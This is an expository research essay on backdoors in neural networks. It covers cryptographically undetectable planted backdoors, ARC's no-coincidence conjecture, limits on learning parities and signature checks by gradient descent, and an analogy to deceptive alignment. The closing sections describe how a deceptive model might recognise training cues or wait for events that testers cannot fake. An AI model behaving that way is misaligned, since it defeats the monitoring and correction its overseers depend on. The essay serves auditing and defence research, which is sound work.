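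In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor knows the bad behavior and tried to work out what sets it off. They looked only for triggers with a meaning, such as the year being 2028, and excluded arbitrary strings, such as a prompt ending in "abc123". A digital signature is an extreme case of such a string. They called their results preliminary and have stopped pursuing this approach.

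The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has responded to the theorems most directly. Its researchers believe every surprising property of a computation has an explanation, and their paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* states a version of this belief as a mathematical conjecture. The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every step can be undone, with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and a random circuit maps each of them to an output that also ends in n zeros with probability about 2⁻ⁿ. The probability that this happens for none of them is about e^(−2ⁿ), or roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵ when n is 10.

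ARC conjectures that an efficient checking program can accept every circuit that has this property, given a short hint, while rejecting 99% of random circuits whatever the hint. ARC allows exceptions because a checker that never accepted a circuit without the property would imply that NP equals coNP, which most theorists doubt.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, proposed using random neural networks instead of reversible circuits. They proved that very wide networks give nearly independent outputs for different inputs if the activation function is nonlinear and its average output is zero when its input follows a standard normal distribution. ReLU's average is about 0.40, so it meets this condition only after that average is subtracted.

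Undetectable backdoors are compatible with ARC's belief. In honest Fourier weights, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if every gᵢ·s were near a half-integer for a single direction s. In backdoored weights, the key is a short explanation of this pattern. Anyone who has the key can check it, but nobody can find it efficiently from the weights.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says it is very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he is unsure how hard they are to find. A planted backdoor is an extreme case of that difficulty, since the attacker can generate the weights quickly but the auditor can't recover the key.

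The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by Mike Winer, accepts that mechanistic analysis of a network's weights after training would be "hopeless in the worst case" if someone had obfuscated them. ARC therefore plans to monitor training and record each new piece of structure as it enters the weights. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the resulting explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, so an algorithm rather than a person would have to use it to estimate how the network behaves.

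A training record can miss a backdoor planted before the record begins. With the Fourier backdoor, the attacker plants it while drawing the first-layer weights, before training starts, so an auditor who had the training data and the random numbers could replay the whole training run and find nothing wrong. ARC's plan suits a developer who generates the random numbers and trains the model herself. The bank would depend on Snoogle for the record, and Snoogle could leave out how it drew the weights.

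## Whether ordinary training could hide a backdoor as well

A developer who draws her own random numbers and trains the model herself rules out backdoors that an attacker plants through those numbers. She could still end up with a backdoor if someone poisoned her data, or if training produced harmful behavior that nobody intended. People still disagree about whether gradient descent could hide such a backdoor as well as cryptography can.

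The table compares learned backdoors with two kinds of planted ones.

| | Signature backdoor | Backdoor in frozen random weights | Learned backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the mechanism comes from | A circuit that the attacker adds | The distribution from which the attacker draws the first layer | Gradient descent on poisoned data |
| Who holds a key | The attacker, even after others see triggered inputs | The attacker, until someone compares an input with its triggered version | Nobody exclusively, since anyone who learns the trigger can use it |
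| Whether near-copies of the trigger work | No, unless the attacker adds error correction | Only if they are extremely close | Often |
| Whether it shares features with normal behavior | No | Yes, it uses the same first-layer weights | Partly |
| Clean reference | Any training procedure, but only for tests that query the model | Honest training with properly drawn random weights | Ordinary trained models, with no proof of indistinguishability |
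| What further training does | Usually nothing | Unknown if it changes the first layer, which the proofs assume stays fixed | Some backdoors survive it, but enough retraining removes them |

Eggen and colleagues point out that fine-tuning for long enough amounts to retraining, which is why it eventually removes a learned backdoor.

### Why gradient descent fails on parities

Gradient descent lowers the average error through many small changes to the weights. A network that responds even weakly to a sticker on a stop sign fits the poisoned images slightly better than one that ignores it, so training can strengthen the response gradually. This may also explain why near-copies of a learned trigger often work.

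Parity functions don't allow gradual progress. A parity function depends on whether the number of 1s in some subset of the input's bits is odd or even, and the simplest backdoor of 2022 used such functions. If the subset is 20 secret bits out of 100 and the inputs are random, a network that has found 19 of them is still right only half the time, because the missing bit is as likely to be 0 as 1. Its error doesn't fall until it has found all 20, and there are about 5 × 10²⁰ possible subsets of that size.

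Anyone can recover the subset from slightly more than 100 examples by solving linear equations. But Michael Kearns proved in 1998 that no algorithm can find it efficiently if it is given only approximate averages over the data, and the gradient used in training is roughly such an average.

Kearns's theorem doesn't fully explain what happens in practice. In the theorem, an adversary can choose the small errors in the averages, whereas in ordinary training the errors come from the random choice of examples. The theorem also shows only that each algorithm fails on some parity, which leaves open whether a particular parity is hard.

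In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved that ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained by a version of gradient descent that adds random noise, fail to learn any particular parity of enough bits. Such a network needs only k + 1 hidden units to compute the parity of k bits. But with random weights, the useful part of a unit's gradient has a mean square of less than about 6e^(−k/4). For 200 bits, its typical size is below 4 × 10⁻¹¹, and training is little more than a random walk. The constants in the full theorem are loose, so with 10,000 inputs, 10,000 units, noise of variance 1 and a million steps, the theorem applies only to parities of about 2,440 bits or more.

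Real networks fail much sooner. Shoshani and Shamir cite experiments in which standard gradient methods could not learn parities on inputs of even moderate length.

Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, proved limits on how well standard stochastic gradient descent, with no added noise, can learn functions that depend on only a few secret directions in the input. If the gradient carries too little information about those directions, the weights' alignment with them stays near 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs. When d is 10,000, that is 0.01, compared with 1 for perfect alignment. Two-layer networks trained this way therefore can't learn periodic functions of a secret direction from polynomially many examples. Continuous LWE, the problem behind the Fourier backdoor, hides its secret in a function of this type.

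In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) examined where training gets stuck in a simplified model that can compute parities. They proved that the model has no bad local minima among solutions that keep the weights as small as possible. Instead, a half-learned parity of n bits lies at a very flat point, where moving a small distance r lowers the error by at most about r^(n/2), or 10⁻⁵⁰ for 100 bits and a distance of 0.1.

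### Learning a signature check

Ordinary training is even less likely to produce a signature check. Ordinary data contain no valid signatures, so a half-built verification circuit would not improve the network's answers, and gradient descent would have no training signal to complete it.

An attacker could add signed examples to the training data. The network would probably learn an easier rule, such as responding to any random-looking bits where the signature should be. The attacker could prevent this by adding examples with invalid signatures and normal labels. The network would then have to learn to verify signatures, and an almost correct circuit for this would probably do little better than a wrong one.

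The security of the signature scheme doesn't prove that learning verification is impossible, because anyone with the public verification key can write the circuit down. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a closer result about decryption, a theorem by Klivans and Sherstov. It concerns functions that output 1 only when several weighted sums of the input all pass their thresholds. Small two-layer networks can compute these functions, which can decrypt messages in a lattice-based encryption scheme. Anyone can encrypt known messages with the public key to produce unlimited training examples, so an efficient method for learning these functions could learn to read other people's messages. If the encryption is secure, no such method exists, whether or not it uses gradient descent. As *From Approximation to Emergence* points out, this doesn't mean that practical networks can't learn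 from ordinary data.

*The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (Takhanov, 2025) calculates how much the gradient depends on the secret in learning with errors (LWE). At sizes used in practice, the gradient's variance across possible secrets is around 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. The variance of the sampling noise is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so detecting the secret's effect would take roughly 10⁸⁰⁰ examples.

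Takhanov's bound depends heavily on the inputs. With 512 coordinates and arithmetic modulo 3,329, it is about 10⁻⁸⁹⁸ for uniformly random inputs, ignoring constants, but about 10⁻⁷⁴ if every coordinate is 0 or 1. If there were only 20 coordinates, each 0 or 1, the bound would no longer rule out learning. Recent attempts to break LWE with neural networks exploit this dependence by first making the inputs less random.

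### Hard patterns that training can learn

Gradient descent can learn parities if someone designs the network for it. Barzilai and Shamir cite a highly artificial example, and Shoshani and Shamir explain that the network's structure and starting weights make it solve the linear equations during training. An attacker who supplied such a network would be deliberately building in the ability to learn parities.

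Training in stages is less contrived. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, trained a simplified one-layer transformer to compute a parity by writing out each intermediate result. They then removed these intermediate results one at a time and proved that the network learns to give the answer directly. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a similar method but arranges those results as a tree of two-bit parities. Its experiments used 16 secret bits and 2,000 training steps, in stages of 500.

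An attacker who controls the training data could therefore supply the intermediate results, so that gradient descent learns a trigger it would not find from final answers alone. But these results depend on the secret bits, so whoever supplies them must know those bits, and ordinary data are unlikely to contain the results by accident. Both papers are about learning, not concealment, and neither proves that the resulting weights look like a clean network's.

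Networks can also learn some patterns that only look random. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) tested linear congruential generators, which multiply the last number by a constant, add another constant and keep the remainder after dividing by a modulus. Transformers learned to predict their output for moduli up to 2³². Tao and Barkeshli's *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) studied generators that also scramble the bits of each number. Transformers learned to predict these for moduli up to 2²², even when given only one bit of each output.

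Neither kind of generator is cryptographically secure, and the second result may not extend to much larger moduli. The number of outputs a model needed grew in proportion to the square root of the modulus m, which is about 2,000 when m is 2²². At that rate, a model would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ outputs for a 128-bit modulus.

Neural networks have also had some success at recognizing the output of weakened ciphers, but *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) reports that this success doesn't extend to the full ciphers. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 were found by using already trained models for research, not by training a network to imitate a cipher.

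Even without cryptography, a trigger can be hard to find. Gradient descent easily learns a short string of random tokens because the poisoned data contain it, but an auditor without those data has to search for the string. Hughes and colleagues ran gradient searches on models whose backdoors came from ordinary training, and recovered none of the planted triggers.

### Weaknesses that nobody planted

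Cryptographic hardness can also arise without anyone intending it. Bogdanov and colleagues showed that even an honestly drawn random first layer has collisions that no efficient method can find. They were surprised to find this in a standard building block of machine learning, because cryptography usually relies on rigid arithmetic that networks can't easily carry out or learn from noisy data.

*Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?* (2025) gives evidence that similar collisions are hard to find in square-wave perceptrons, simple networks whose units alternate between two outputs as their weighted input grows. The evidence is an "overlap gap", which means that solutions are either very similar or very different, with none in between. Such gaps tend to defeat methods that improve a solution step by step, but they don't prove that every efficient method fails.

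An auditor therefore can't certify that such a network has no collisions, even if nobody tampered with it. But collisions that nobody can find are much less dangerous than a backdoor, because nobody has the key and an ordinary input is extremely unlikely to produce one by chance. They would matter if someone discovered a faster way to search for them. The theorem covers only weights that training leaves fixed, so it doesn't show that training would create hidden collisions in the weights it adjusts.

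Trained weights have weaknesses that are much easier to exploit. The triggers that Eggen and colleagues built worked on an average of about half of the images they targeted, even in clean classifiers. Building a trigger took at most 500 images from the chosen category, so anyone with the model and some suitable pictures could build one.

A keyed backdoor lets its owner do something that others can't. The attacker gets this advantage by choosing a secret first and then building the network around it, which ordinary training doesn't do. The random collisions give no one such an advantage because they are useless, and neither do the weaknesses in trained classifiers, because anyone who looks can find them. When someone has poisoned the data, the closest thing to a key is knowing which examples they added. An auditor could learn this by finding those examples, or by getting the model to reproduce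 them, as Microsoft's scanner does.

### Obscure without being obfuscated

An auditor can miss a backdoor even if it has no key. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuits. They consider it "much more plausible" that a trained model would be obfuscated in an informal sense, meaning its computation would be too tangled for anyone to follow.

Some research on trained models supports this. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* describes findings that language models do arithmetic with "bags of heuristics", collections of simple rules that each respond to particular input patterns. An auditor looking for a single addition procedure would not find one.

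Tsilivis and colleagues found that even a network trained on explicit steps may not keep them in a recognizable form. Wide transformers succeeded in absorbing a step-by-step calculation more often than deep ones with the same number of weights, which suggests that the steps don't simply become successive layers. The networks also did worse on unfamiliar kinds of input as they absorbed more steps, and sometimes they had learned shortcuts instead of the original procedure.

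If a learned backdoor is hidden only because the network is hard to understand, the attacker has no guarantee that it will stay hidden from better tools or a more capable auditor. Progress in interpretability could therefore make a real difference for learned backdoors, though it may not come soon enough. Better tools can't reliably detect a white-box undetectable backdoor unless they break the cryptographic assumption behind it.

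### The analogy with deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly because an AI system might develop something similar without an attacker. Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility in 2019 and called it deceptive alignment. An advanced system might learn to cooperate when it detects subtle cues that it is in training, and to stop cooperating when those cues are missing.

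In terms of the runtime detection game, the ordinary inputs are the training data and the clean function f is a fully cooperative model. The backdoored function f* is the deceptive model, and the trigger x* is an input on which it doesn't cooperate. The two models behave alike in training because such inputs are rare there. Detecting triggers as they arrive is a reasonable goal here because the developer can monitor the model while people use it.

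Christiano and colleagues identify a flaw in the analogy. In the game, the attacker's method has to work for a trigger drawn at random, but in ordinary training the trigger depends on the model's architecture and training data, so it could be an input on which a defense fails.

This matters for the voting defense, which relies on new models trained on the suspect model's answers. If ordinary training made the suspect model deceptive, it might do the same to the new ones. They could then agree with the suspect model's uncooperative answer, and the defender would see nothing unusual.

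Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about mechanistic defenses. A deceptive model needs some way to detect whether it is in training, and a defense that recognized this mechanism would not depend on how the trigger arose. They acknowledge that there are few examples of such defenses.

Because of the limits on gradient descent, training that rewards only final behavior would probably not build a signature check from scratch. A deceptive model would more likely rely on cues it can recognize from ordinary data, such as a date. But a capable model would not need to learn cryptography from labeled examples. It might read how signature verification works and follow the instructions, or wait for a public event that its testers couldn't fake.

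*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how much of this a transformer could do without writing anything down. A transformer can carry out only a fixed number of sequential steps each time it produces a token, so a long sequential calculation has to pass through the text it generates. In the paper's experiments, small transformers trained to write out their steps solved algebra problems of every length tested, but did no better than guessing once the researchers erased the steps. A monitor could look for the calculation in the generated text, although the theorem doesn't guarantee that the text will be readable. The limit also doesn't rule out every signature check, since the 2022 version that puts a transcript of the verification in the signature needs only four layers.

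The developer's main advantage over the bank is access to the whole training process, including the data. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this might be enough to detect the trigger even in an informally obfuscated model. They compare this access to having the unpunctured key K in their proof, which would reveal the clean function's answer. A training record contains far more information than the key, but nobody knows how to use it to calculate what a cooperative model would have done.
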